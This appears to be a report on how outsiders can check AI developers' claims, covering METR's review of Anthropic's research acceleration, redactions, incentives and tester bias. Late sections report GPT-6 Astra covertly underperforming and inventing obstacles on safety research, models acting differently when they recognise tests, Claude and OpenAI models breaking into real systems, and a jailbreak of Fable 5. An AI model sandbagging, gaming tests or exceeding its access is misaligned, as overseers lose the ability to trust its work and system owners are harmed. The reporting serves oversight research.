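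Cursor published the code, so outsiders could examine it within days. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026), a programmer's blog post, reported that the code did not compile and that many earlier versions in a row had also failed their automatic checks. Other programmers pointed out that the browser used existing libraries for some central jobs, including parts of Servo, a human-written browser engine. Cursor then repaired the code, and the programmer Simon Willison opened real web pages with it, though with visible faults.

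The agents had produced a large program that partly worked, which would have been remarkable a year earlier. But "from scratch" was an overstatement, and line count was a poor measure of what they had achieved. Later that month, the programmer who had criticised Cursor directed a single agent to build a basic browser in about three days, using roughly 20,000 lines of code.

Cursor's engineers also contributed to the result before the run, by trying several ways of organising the agents and settling on one in which some planned the work and others carried it out. As with the framework behind the GTG-1002 attacks, "autonomous" described only the run, not the preparation for it.

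### The enzyme discovery

In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen and called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.

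Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). This reply addresses the suspicion of copying but not the question of guidance. In early October, nobody yet knew what the enzyme system did.

The search took about 20,000 agent-hours in total, but it doesn't show that Claude can do a task of that length. METR doesn't count a task as long if people could easily divide it among themselves, and its example is looking for a needle in a ten-million-word haystack. Much of a database search can be divided this way. The harder parts are deciding what to look for and recognising which of many odd results is worth pursuing, and a biologist's guidance would matter most there.

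### What a log of human input would settle

A headline saying that 950 agents searched for 21 hours could describe two very different searches. In one, a biologist types a single request and reads the agents' shortlist 21 hours later. In the other, biologists look at the early results after three hours, tell the agents to concentrate on one family of enzymes, discard most of the results and choose the system that looks most interesting.

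A log would help separate what the agents did alone from what people contributed if it recorded every human message with its time, including the original instructions and any hints about where to look. It would also need to include each time people stopped or restarted agents, corrected their work or chose among their results. It should cover similar attempts that failed, because a company that tries fifty projects and announces the best one has made an important choice itself. For Cursor's browser, the log would show whether anyone intervened during the week and what people repaired afterwards.

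With such a record, outsiders could replace "by AI alone" with a specific statement, such as "people wrote two pages of instructions, intervened four times and picked one result out of thirty." They could also test how much the interventions mattered by running the agents again without them.

The log would not settle whether the enzyme finding was original. A model can repeat an idea from its training data without prompting, so Anthropic would also have to search that data for earlier descriptions of the system. To rule out a leak of the Copenhagen team's work, someone outside the company would need to check who had access to the team's conversations with Claude.

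## Reviews with access to company records

A log could show how much of a single project AI did. A claim that AI is speeding up all of a company's research is harder to check, because most of the evidence is private: scores for unreleased models, spending on computing, staff numbers and the daily work of engineers. Public models are a poor substitute for this evidence, because if a company's latest model is better than the trend predicted, the cause might be AI assistance, more computing power or a person's good idea.

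The claim matters because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds its own successor even faster. If that happened quickly enough, people might be unable to oversee it.

### What Anthropic's own figures measure

Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) takes its headline from a securities filing. In the same filing, Anthropic said that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. These figures measure the amount of code and Claude's share of it, but not the speed of research. If an engineer still writes 100 lines a day and Claude adds 900 that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write, Claude's share is 90% but the original work is no faster.

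Anthropic accepts part of this objection. Its *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold increase in lines of code for the second quarter and calls it "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to infer the real gain from that figure in a post. Readers pointed out that if coding takes half of a researcher's time, and every line needs a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding could only double the output. An eightfold rise therefore means either that the other work has also sped up or that people now write far more code for each useful result. One reader described the second case, in which a team tests more ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

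The other figure is more relevant to the question. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it depends on what they classify as leading and whether they overrate work by other copies of Claude. To test this, outsiders would need to rate a random sample of the same work without seeing the models' ratings. Even if the 26% is accurate, it doesn't measure the speed of development, because Claude might be leading the least important quarter of the work.

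Staff surveys are no better as evidence. In July, METR (2026) compared two self-reported productivity gains, one of about fourfold from the Mythos Preview system card and one of about twofold from a METR study, and noted that both sources urged great caution about the figures. Four of the 18 people in Anthropic's survey thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher given three months of work on its scaffold.

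### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR was able to examine the evidence behind such figures. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team put in the hours of roughly two and a half full-time employees at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR's own list of the data, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), also includes measures of each stage of training and forecasts for a future model.

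*Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a broad grant of access for safety reviews that October. But according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR mostly analysed Anthropic's measurements rather than repeating them.

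METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. METR compared how fast scores on it rose before and after October 2025.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
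|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from the index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the index | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR suggests that the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. The evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers. Scripps News left out this limitation in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), which reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

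Adding the scores of unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in one of Anthropic's system cards, to 1.9. Mowshowitz points out that a single jump when Mythos arrived, with the same pace before and after it, could explain the public models' scores alone. The unreleased models' scores are hard to reconcile with that explanation.

The distinction between a jump and a faster pace matters because a jump might never recur. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum user redrew METR's published chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one also fit the data well. That is still a large acceleration, but noticeably less than a doubling.

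### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, meaning 80% of the increase in pace, not of all progress. If the old pace was 1 and the new one is 2, AI contributes 0.8 of the extra 1, so the pace without AI would be 1.2. AI would then be multiplying the pace by about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2). If the new pace is instead 1.4, the lower estimate, the multiple is only about 1.3.

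METR was confident that faster growth in computing did not explain the acceleration, but it thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the public can't assess the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the full version.

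Cotra also estimates how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the overall pace. Progress comes from computing power, which grows at rate *c*, and methods, which improve at rate *m*, so the overall pace is *c* + *m*. If the pace doubles while *c* stays the same, methods must improve at a rate of 2*m* + *c*, which is 2 + *c*/*m* times the old rate. If computing power used to contribute 50% to 100% as much as methods, the multiple is 2.5 to 3. Cotra widens this range to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty, including about how much of the speed-up comes from AI.

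Better methods require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, which would make the rate of improvement grow with the square root of labour. Improving methods two to three times as fast would then take four to nine times as much labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times.

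Anthropic staff informally report a twelvefold gain, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the calculated range of four to nine. The agreement is weak support because surveys of this kind have proved unreliable and the calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. If labour mattered twice as much as computing, the range would fall to about three to five.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by explaining its redactions. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and to state whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could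 accelerate other AI developers".

That reason is plausible, because publishing details of how a company trains its models faster would help competitors and might speed up the race that worries METR. But withholding them also suits Anthropic commercially, and outsiders can't tell why the company removed any given passage. METR did publish a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz notes that the missing material includes an analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers must take on trust METR's finding that nothing obvious would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

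The redacted evidence would not necessarily settle the matter. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about how to combine it.

Reviews can be published without redaction on this scale. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where METR noted otherwise, none of the information redacted from the report was important to its conclusions. A review of how quickly a company is improving its models is probably harder to publish, because the best evidence is also the most valuable to a rival.

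### The August risk report and the threshold

METR also compared what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

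METR's data are not precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The public statement may have been literally true, but it placed the company on the safe side of a threshold when its own staff were unsure which side it was on. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low. It also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

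In May, METR (2026) had also found that Anthropic's previous report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that was too small and poorly framed. The February report depended heavily on unpublished evidence, and METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. The August review shows why such a check matters, since METR found the discrepancy only because it could read both versions.

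The threshold is a line in Anthropic's safety policy. As Cotra summarises the July 2026 policy, it applies when two conditions hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to more computing power or other inputs.

In early November, Cotra quoted a securities filing in which Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and argued that METR's evidence showed the company already had. On 10 November, Anthropic said in its amended S-1 filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

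The policy allows for that, because expected progress is enough. But the wording means Anthropic has accepted the consequence of METR's finding without accepting the finding. The second condition is also open to disagreement. On the calculation above, AI's own contribution would be a multiple of about 1.7 even if the total were exactly two, but the policy requires only that AI be a plausible explanation for the doubling.

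### A check made from published data

A company can also release a measurement and let outsiders analyse it. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published a record of the company's pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. Loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki wanted developers to use the measure as a basis for shared safety standards.

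Two days later, METR published a reanalysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined 13 models, all tested on the same set of OpenAI's own code, and fitted two straight lines to the results, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between) fell by 2% a year before the break and 14% a year after it.

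A sevenfold change in loss does not mean that research is going seven times as fast or that AI is the cause. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argued that METR should have considered a simpler explanation: OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, and a model that arrived around March 2026 combined the research delayed over that period. In that case, the steep line shows OpenAI catching up. This is a serious alternative because the break occurs at about the right time.

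Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note of 5 December on why two capability indexes stayed on trend while OpenAI's loss did not. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as long reasoning, a difference that loss does not measure. METR had reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports.

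Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it to set limits. Loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches the model to write code and solve problems, so it can't capture improvements made in that stage.

Publishing the data let anyone propose a rival explanation, whereas the redactions in the Anthropic assessment largely prevented that. But outsiders still can't repeat the measurement. OpenAI chose the models and the test code, and only OpenAI can see whether that code resembles its later models' training data.

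### The investigation of the test break-ins

METR's other review at Anthropic concerns the incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Anthropic agreed to give METR transcripts from both within and outside the period of the incidents, and to let employees share confidential information. The first agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

As of 5 December, METR's website listed no findings from this investigation, although METR had published a brief investigation of the OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic had already discovered the fourth incident, however, through records it was gathering for METR's review.

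### Who controls a review

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the acceleration assessment, though it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for data analysis. METR's *Updates* reports funding commitments of around $71 million over six months, so it can afford to refuse fees. But it depends on companies for access, and a company that dislikes one review can decline the next one.

METR's record suggests that this has not made it reluctant to criticise the companies. It criticised two of Anthropic's risk reports and found new weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so it had not set out to reach the November estimate. But independent judgement can't make up for missing evidence. Anthropic offered the data, produced most of the measurements and decided what the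 public could read.

Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said of AI companies in September that "we can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models". Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that Chan, who was speaking to reporters, worries that companies run their models internally without the usual safeguards, so published tests may not reflect how the companies use the models. Independence is a matter of degree in this small field, and Chan was the lead author of a recent paper on AI-driven research whose co-authors included Pachocki and an Anthropic co-founder.

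A review also depends on what employees feel free to tell the reviewer. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak says that the company objected to the manner of communicating with METR, and that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

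Without the messages and the policies, outsiders can't tell whose account is right. A company can have good reasons to control how confidential material is shared outside the company, and an employee can break a reasonable rule while raising a valid concern. But the three also wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If they are right, future reviews will suffer too, because METR's assessment of Anthropic drew on about fifteen staff interviews, and such interviews would be much less informative if employees were afraid to speak. Anthropic's agreement on the break-ins addresses this risk by giving employees permission to share confidential information with METR.

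## Who gains from exaggerating or understating

When a company controls the evidence behind a claim, outsiders often ask what it gains by making that claim. It is reasonable to ask the same about nearly everyone in these disputes, and many of them could gain from either exaggerating or understating the danger.

### Why a developer might frighten or reassure

The best-known accusation came from David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, who said in October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). He meant that the company was scaring the government into passing strict rules that only Anthropic could easily follow, which would shut out start-ups and open-weight models. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Sacks wrote that people were wondering whether the company was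 the industry's "boy who cried wolf". He added that it would have "a serious credibility problem" if the threats didn't materialize (Tangermann, *Top Security Experts Alarmed by Power of Anthropic’s New Hacker AI*).

Sacks's test could make an accurate warning look false. If Anthropic's partners act on the warning and repair their software before attackers get similar models, few attacks will follow. Sacks also has his own interests. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* notes that he made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies, many of which would prefer lighter rules.

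Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the charge in August 2026 by saying that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and favour smaller ones (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies whose revenue or training spending is below a threshold, or apply only to the most advanced models. That counts against the simplest version of Sacks's theory, though such rules could still burden a large rival or the maker of a very capable open-weight model.

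A frightening claim might also attract investors, because a model that is too dangerous to sell sounds more advanced than its rivals. Marcus points out in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Anthropic's valuation leapt after the April warning and that the company released a version with safeguards two months later. But the business was growing very fast anyway. Figures in Kahn's article imply that Anthropic's annual rate of revenue rose more than fivefold between the end of 2025 and May 2026, when investors valued the company at $965 billion. The timing is therefore weak evidence of how much the warning contributed. Anthropic had also said it would release the model once it had safeguards.

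Anthropic said it held the model back to give defenders a head start. It also promised $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations, on top of free use for its partners. Restricting the model meant giving up sales, at least for a time, but it also introduced the product to some of the world's largest companies. Anthropic could have welcomed that publicity and still been sincere about safety.

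Anthropic then applied to sell shares to the public. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risks in the 335-page filing, compared with 38 pages for SpaceX. Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) quotes the filing's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Despite these warnings, the company sold about $81 billion of shares in November and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Investors could also see the company's revenue, so the sale doesn't show that the warnings raised the price.

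Companies have equally strong reasons to play a danger down, because under a safety framework an alarming test result can force them to spend money and lose time. Kahn reports that OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face, and that some of its largest training runs were still on hold in August while it added controls. OpenAI attributed the new controls to the break-in and to its finding that GPT-6 Astra posed "critical" cyber risks.

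Disclosing an incident can also help people who want to sue. Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits sued five AI developers, and their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had disclosed itself. Companies can also be sued for agreeing to be cautious together. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* describes a suit arguing that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to coordinate a slowdown.

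The same company can exaggerate a model's capabilities in a product launch and understate them in a risk report. Critics have accused Anthropic of overselling Mythos Preview, and METR found that the company's August risk report understated how much its research had sped up.

### What a motive can and cannot show

A motive to exaggerate makes a company's word less informative, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false. Suppose an outsider thinks a reported feat is as likely to be real as not, and that the company would announce a real feat 90% of the time. The announcement should then change the outsider's estimate by an amount that depends on how often the company would announce a feat that wasn't real:

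- 30% of the time: 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 75% likely to be real
- 60% of the time: 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%
- 90% of the time: 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.9) = 50%

In the last case, the announcement tells the outsider nothing, and their estimate stays at 50%. It would fall below 50% only if the company were more likely to announce false feats than real ones, which would be unusual.

Motive hardly matters once outsiders can inspect the evidence. Testing the FreeBSD attack code shows whether it gives an attacker control of a server, regardless of who benefits from the result. Motive matters most for claims that nobody else can check, such as how much of a hacking campaign Claude carried out. It is also why a party's statements against its own interest are more credible than its other statements.

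### Critics have interests too

AISLE, whose April tests became the sceptics' favourite evidence, competes with Anthropic to find flaws in customers' code. The Next Web's *Avast's former CEO built an AI that found every OpenSSL zero-day* reports AISLE's claim to be ten times as cost-efficient as Mythos. AISLE also has ties to the large developers. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, is an investor, and Stanislav Fort, who wrote up the tests, used to work at Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

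AISLE can profit from alarm as well. In May 2026 it advertised an event for security chiefs called "The Mythos Moment", about preparing for "the AI Exploit Era". If cheap models can find serious flaws, companies have more to fear and AISLE has more to sell them, so the event isn't hypocritical. But AISLE does benefit from the conclusion that the danger is real and Anthropic's model is nothing special. In its favour, AISLE published the high false-alarm rate that became the best argument against its own study.

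Bruce Schneier, a prominent security expert, did a lot to spread AISLE's result. In *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (April 2026), he called the launch "very much a PR play" and wrote that AISLE had replicated Anthropic's findings with older, cheaper models. That overstated the study, in which most of the models failed to explain the OpenBSD flaw fully, even with help. Schneier also reportedly advises AISLE, though the report is based on LinkedIn and unconfirmed. He mentions no such role in that post, in his second April essay citing the company, or in a February post praising its work. If the report is right, he should have told his readers, though the role wouldn't make his arguments wrong.

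An online wiki's entry on the company, *AISLE*, lists endorsements from Schneier and from Daniel Stenberg, the curl developer who called the Mythos launch a marketing stunt. According to the entry, AISLE's homepage has a testimonial from Schneier about the company's "historically unusual concentration" of discoveries. But in Schneier's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026), those words are part of a long quotation from AISLE's own blog. If the wiki describes the homepage correctly, AISLE is presenting its own words as praise from an outsider.

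Schneier's views have been more mixed than his most quoted lines suggest. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier, 2026), he and David Lie complained that the public had seen only "a highlight reel" and asked for the model's false-alarm rate, but also said that Anthropic appeared to be trying to act responsibly. He was much harsher in an interview that month, *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”* (Schneier, 2026), but by May he described Mythos as both real and marketing in *Bruce Schneier, Claude Mythos* (Schneier, 2026). The request for a false-alarm rate was a good one regardless of his ties to AISLE, because anyone could see why the number mattered.

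### Evaluators, academics, journalists and governments

Evaluators depend on developers for access, which gives them a reason to avoid criticizing them. They also gain from alarm, because there is less demand for testing products that seem harmless. The terms of access can distort the public evidence even if every evaluator is honest. According to Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone's on notice*, Anthropic did not let its Glasswing partners share findings with the public or with security teams at other organizations until May 2026. Many of the people who had used Mythos therefore could not freely discuss their findings in the first weeks, when opinions were forming.

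Academics get more attention for a surprising result, whether it is frightening or deflating. A paper saying that AI has crossed a red line will get more readers than one saying that models struggled with identity checks. Some papers also have commercial ties, such as the withdrawn MIT Sloan paper on ransomware, which two employees of a security company co-wrote. Commentators have reputations to protect. Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, reminded readers in June that he had told them "not to panic", so he had a personal stake in the scare proving unfounded.

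Journalists face similar pressures, and Schneier complained that many of them were repeating Anthropic's talking points uncritically. A few have closer connections. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* begins by disclosing that the author's fiancé works at Anthropic. Undisclosed interests do more damage because readers can't allow for them.

Governments have a reason to favour their own industries. An American agency might like to find that Chinese models are behind, because that makes American companies look good and suggests that limits on exports to China are working. It might also like to find them dangerous, because that would justify restricting them. CAISI's test of Kimi K3 supported the conclusion that Chinese models are behind, but CAISI treated the models' safeguards unevenly, which could have biased the result in that direction. However, Kimi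 K3's safeguards hadn't stopped the attacks, AISI took part in the test, and Epoch AI also found a lag using its own methods.

Britain's position differs from America's because it depends on foreign models. Kahn cites a *Financial Times* report that, partly because the Trump administration had temporarily restricted foreign access to Fable 5, the British government was studying how losing access to such models would harm Britain. This dependence gives the government reasons both to stay on good terms with American developers and to emphasize the risks of relying on them.

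### How honest testers understate

A tester can unintentionally report far less than a model's real ability without making any false statement. Refusals, weak scaffolds, tight token limits and outdated checkpoints all lower a score, and their effects compound.

Outsiders are especially prone to these errors, since they tend to have less money and may have only the public version of a model. Their scores are therefore likely to be lower than the developer's even if both are honest. Developers, however, often test under pressure to release, and customers then have months to find better methods. As Stelling and colleagues point out, better scaffolds can raise the risk from a model after its release even though the model hasn't changed.

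A subtler cause of bias is retesting only the unwelcome results, though each retest might look like ordinary care. Suppose a model's true ability is exactly at a danger threshold, so each test is equally likely to put it above or below. If staff accept every low score but repeat the test after a high one, and report a crossing only if both scores are high, they will report a crossing 25% of the time, instead of the 50% expected from a single test. A marketing team that accepted every high score and retested only after a low one would report a crossing 75% of the time.

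Errors that raise scores, such as cheating by the model or tasks whose answers appear in its training data, are usually easier to find than errors that lower them. A tester can look for inflated scores by reading the transcripts of successful runs or writing new tasks. It is much harder to discover what a model could have done with a better tool that nobody thought to try.

### Models that hold back

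All of these explanations assume that the model is performing as well as it can, but OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra sometimes wasn't. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during safety research. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, some presented as safety research and others as research into making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version, compared with about 16% in the capabilities version. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

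The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about tasks such as teaching other models to evade monitors. OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks. A refusal is also much easier for testers to deal with because they can see it, whereas covert underperformance looks like inability, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI didn't find the exact cause.

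OpenAI's experiment measured help with research, not dangerous capabilities. Astra's record scores on cyber tests make it unlikely that it hid most of its hacking skill. Still, a model with doubts about safety research might also have doubts about writing a virus protocol or attacking a network, and if it failed on purpose, a tester would have no obvious reason to suspect it. Comparing results on the same task under two descriptions, as OpenAI did, is a good way to look for deliberate failure, but it would miss a model that held back equally under both.

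Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes replays of a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less often and said more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate alone is not enough to tell whether they were better behaved or better at recognising tests.

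Recognising a test doesn't always make a model more careful. In Anthropic's accidental break-ins, the models had been told they were in a simulation and were too quick to dismiss signs that their targets were real. But in AISI's replays, telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person didn't make it attack less often, so a mistaken belief about the setting probably wasn't the whole explanation there. Test awareness is a bigger problem for claims about what a model is inclined to do than for claims about what it can do, because a model can pretend to be harmless or incompetent but can't fake a working exploit.

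### Penalties and rivals

The share sale exposed Anthropic to a stronger penalty for misleading people. American investors can sue a company whose share-sale documents contain an important falsehood or a misleading omission. The State of AI, a news site, argues that Anthropic had little to lose by warning about existential risk until the filing, which made it legally liable for its statements.

That is only partly right, because the law gives a company more reason to include a far-fetched risk than to omit it. Investors who lose money can complain that nobody warned them, but hardly anyone sues because a warning was too gloomy. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the risk section of the company's filing is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. The length shows that Anthropic's lawyers were thorough, but not how likely the company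 thinks any of these disasters are. The filing is also written for investors, and Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that it includes little about the risks to everyone else.

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, whether they exaggerate the risk or play it down. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can seek a penalty, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. Kahn reports that Anthropic's revenue in August was running at $65 billion a year, which is about $1 million every eight minutes. The embarrassment of losing such a case would probably hurt a large developer far more than the fine.

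SB 53 also lets the state fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, and the results ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere. The wording was so vague that outsiders often couldn't tell whether a company had kept a commitment. Fining companies for breaking their commitments gives them a reason to commit to less. Some frameworks had become weaker over time without a clear explanation, though that doesn't show the law was the cause.

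Reputation may matter more than fines. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies respond to public assessments, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. But reputational damage builds slowly, and companies suffer it more for visible mistakes than for hidden ones. A company that raises a false alarm will be criticized for years, while one that understates a danger may never be found out unless something goes wrong.

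Rival developers have the skill and the motive to expose an exaggeration, but they can't easily do so when the model is restricted, and they may prefer to make the same claim about their own models. Schneier noted that within days of the Mythos announcement, OpenAI said its GPT-5.4-Cyber was also too dangerous for general release. Rivals are a better check on understatement once a model is public, because they would benefit from finding a danger that its maker had missed.

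### Do developers' reports lean one way?

Nobody appears to have measured this systematically. Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies promise, not whether their test results are accurate. Individual cases don't settle the question either, because people are more likely to notice and publish striking disagreements than agreements. METR found Anthropic leaning towards reassurance in one report, but Anthropic had agreed to the review.

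A proper study of bias in developers' claims would start from a complete list of those claims, chosen before anyone knew how they had turned out, and compare each with an outside test of the same checkpoint under similar conditions. If developers were unbiased, their figures should be too high about as often as too low. Among 20 clear disagreements, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5, in either direction, would then occur by chance only about 4% of the time. The study would need to separate launch announcements from risk reports, because a company that exaggerated in one and understated in the other could look unbiased on average. The main obstacle is that outsiders rarely repeat a developer's test, which leaves few pairs to compare.

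## What evidence policymakers should require

In June 2026, a claim about an AI model's hacking ability led the US government, for the first time, to restrict a model that the public was already using. Very few outsiders had read the report behind the claim.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, has filters that block most hacking requests. Within days, Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They referred him to the Treasury secretary, and he told the secretary that other companies' models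 worried him too.

At about 1 p.m. the next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. That afternoon, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use either model in any country. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties in the letter but didn't say why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

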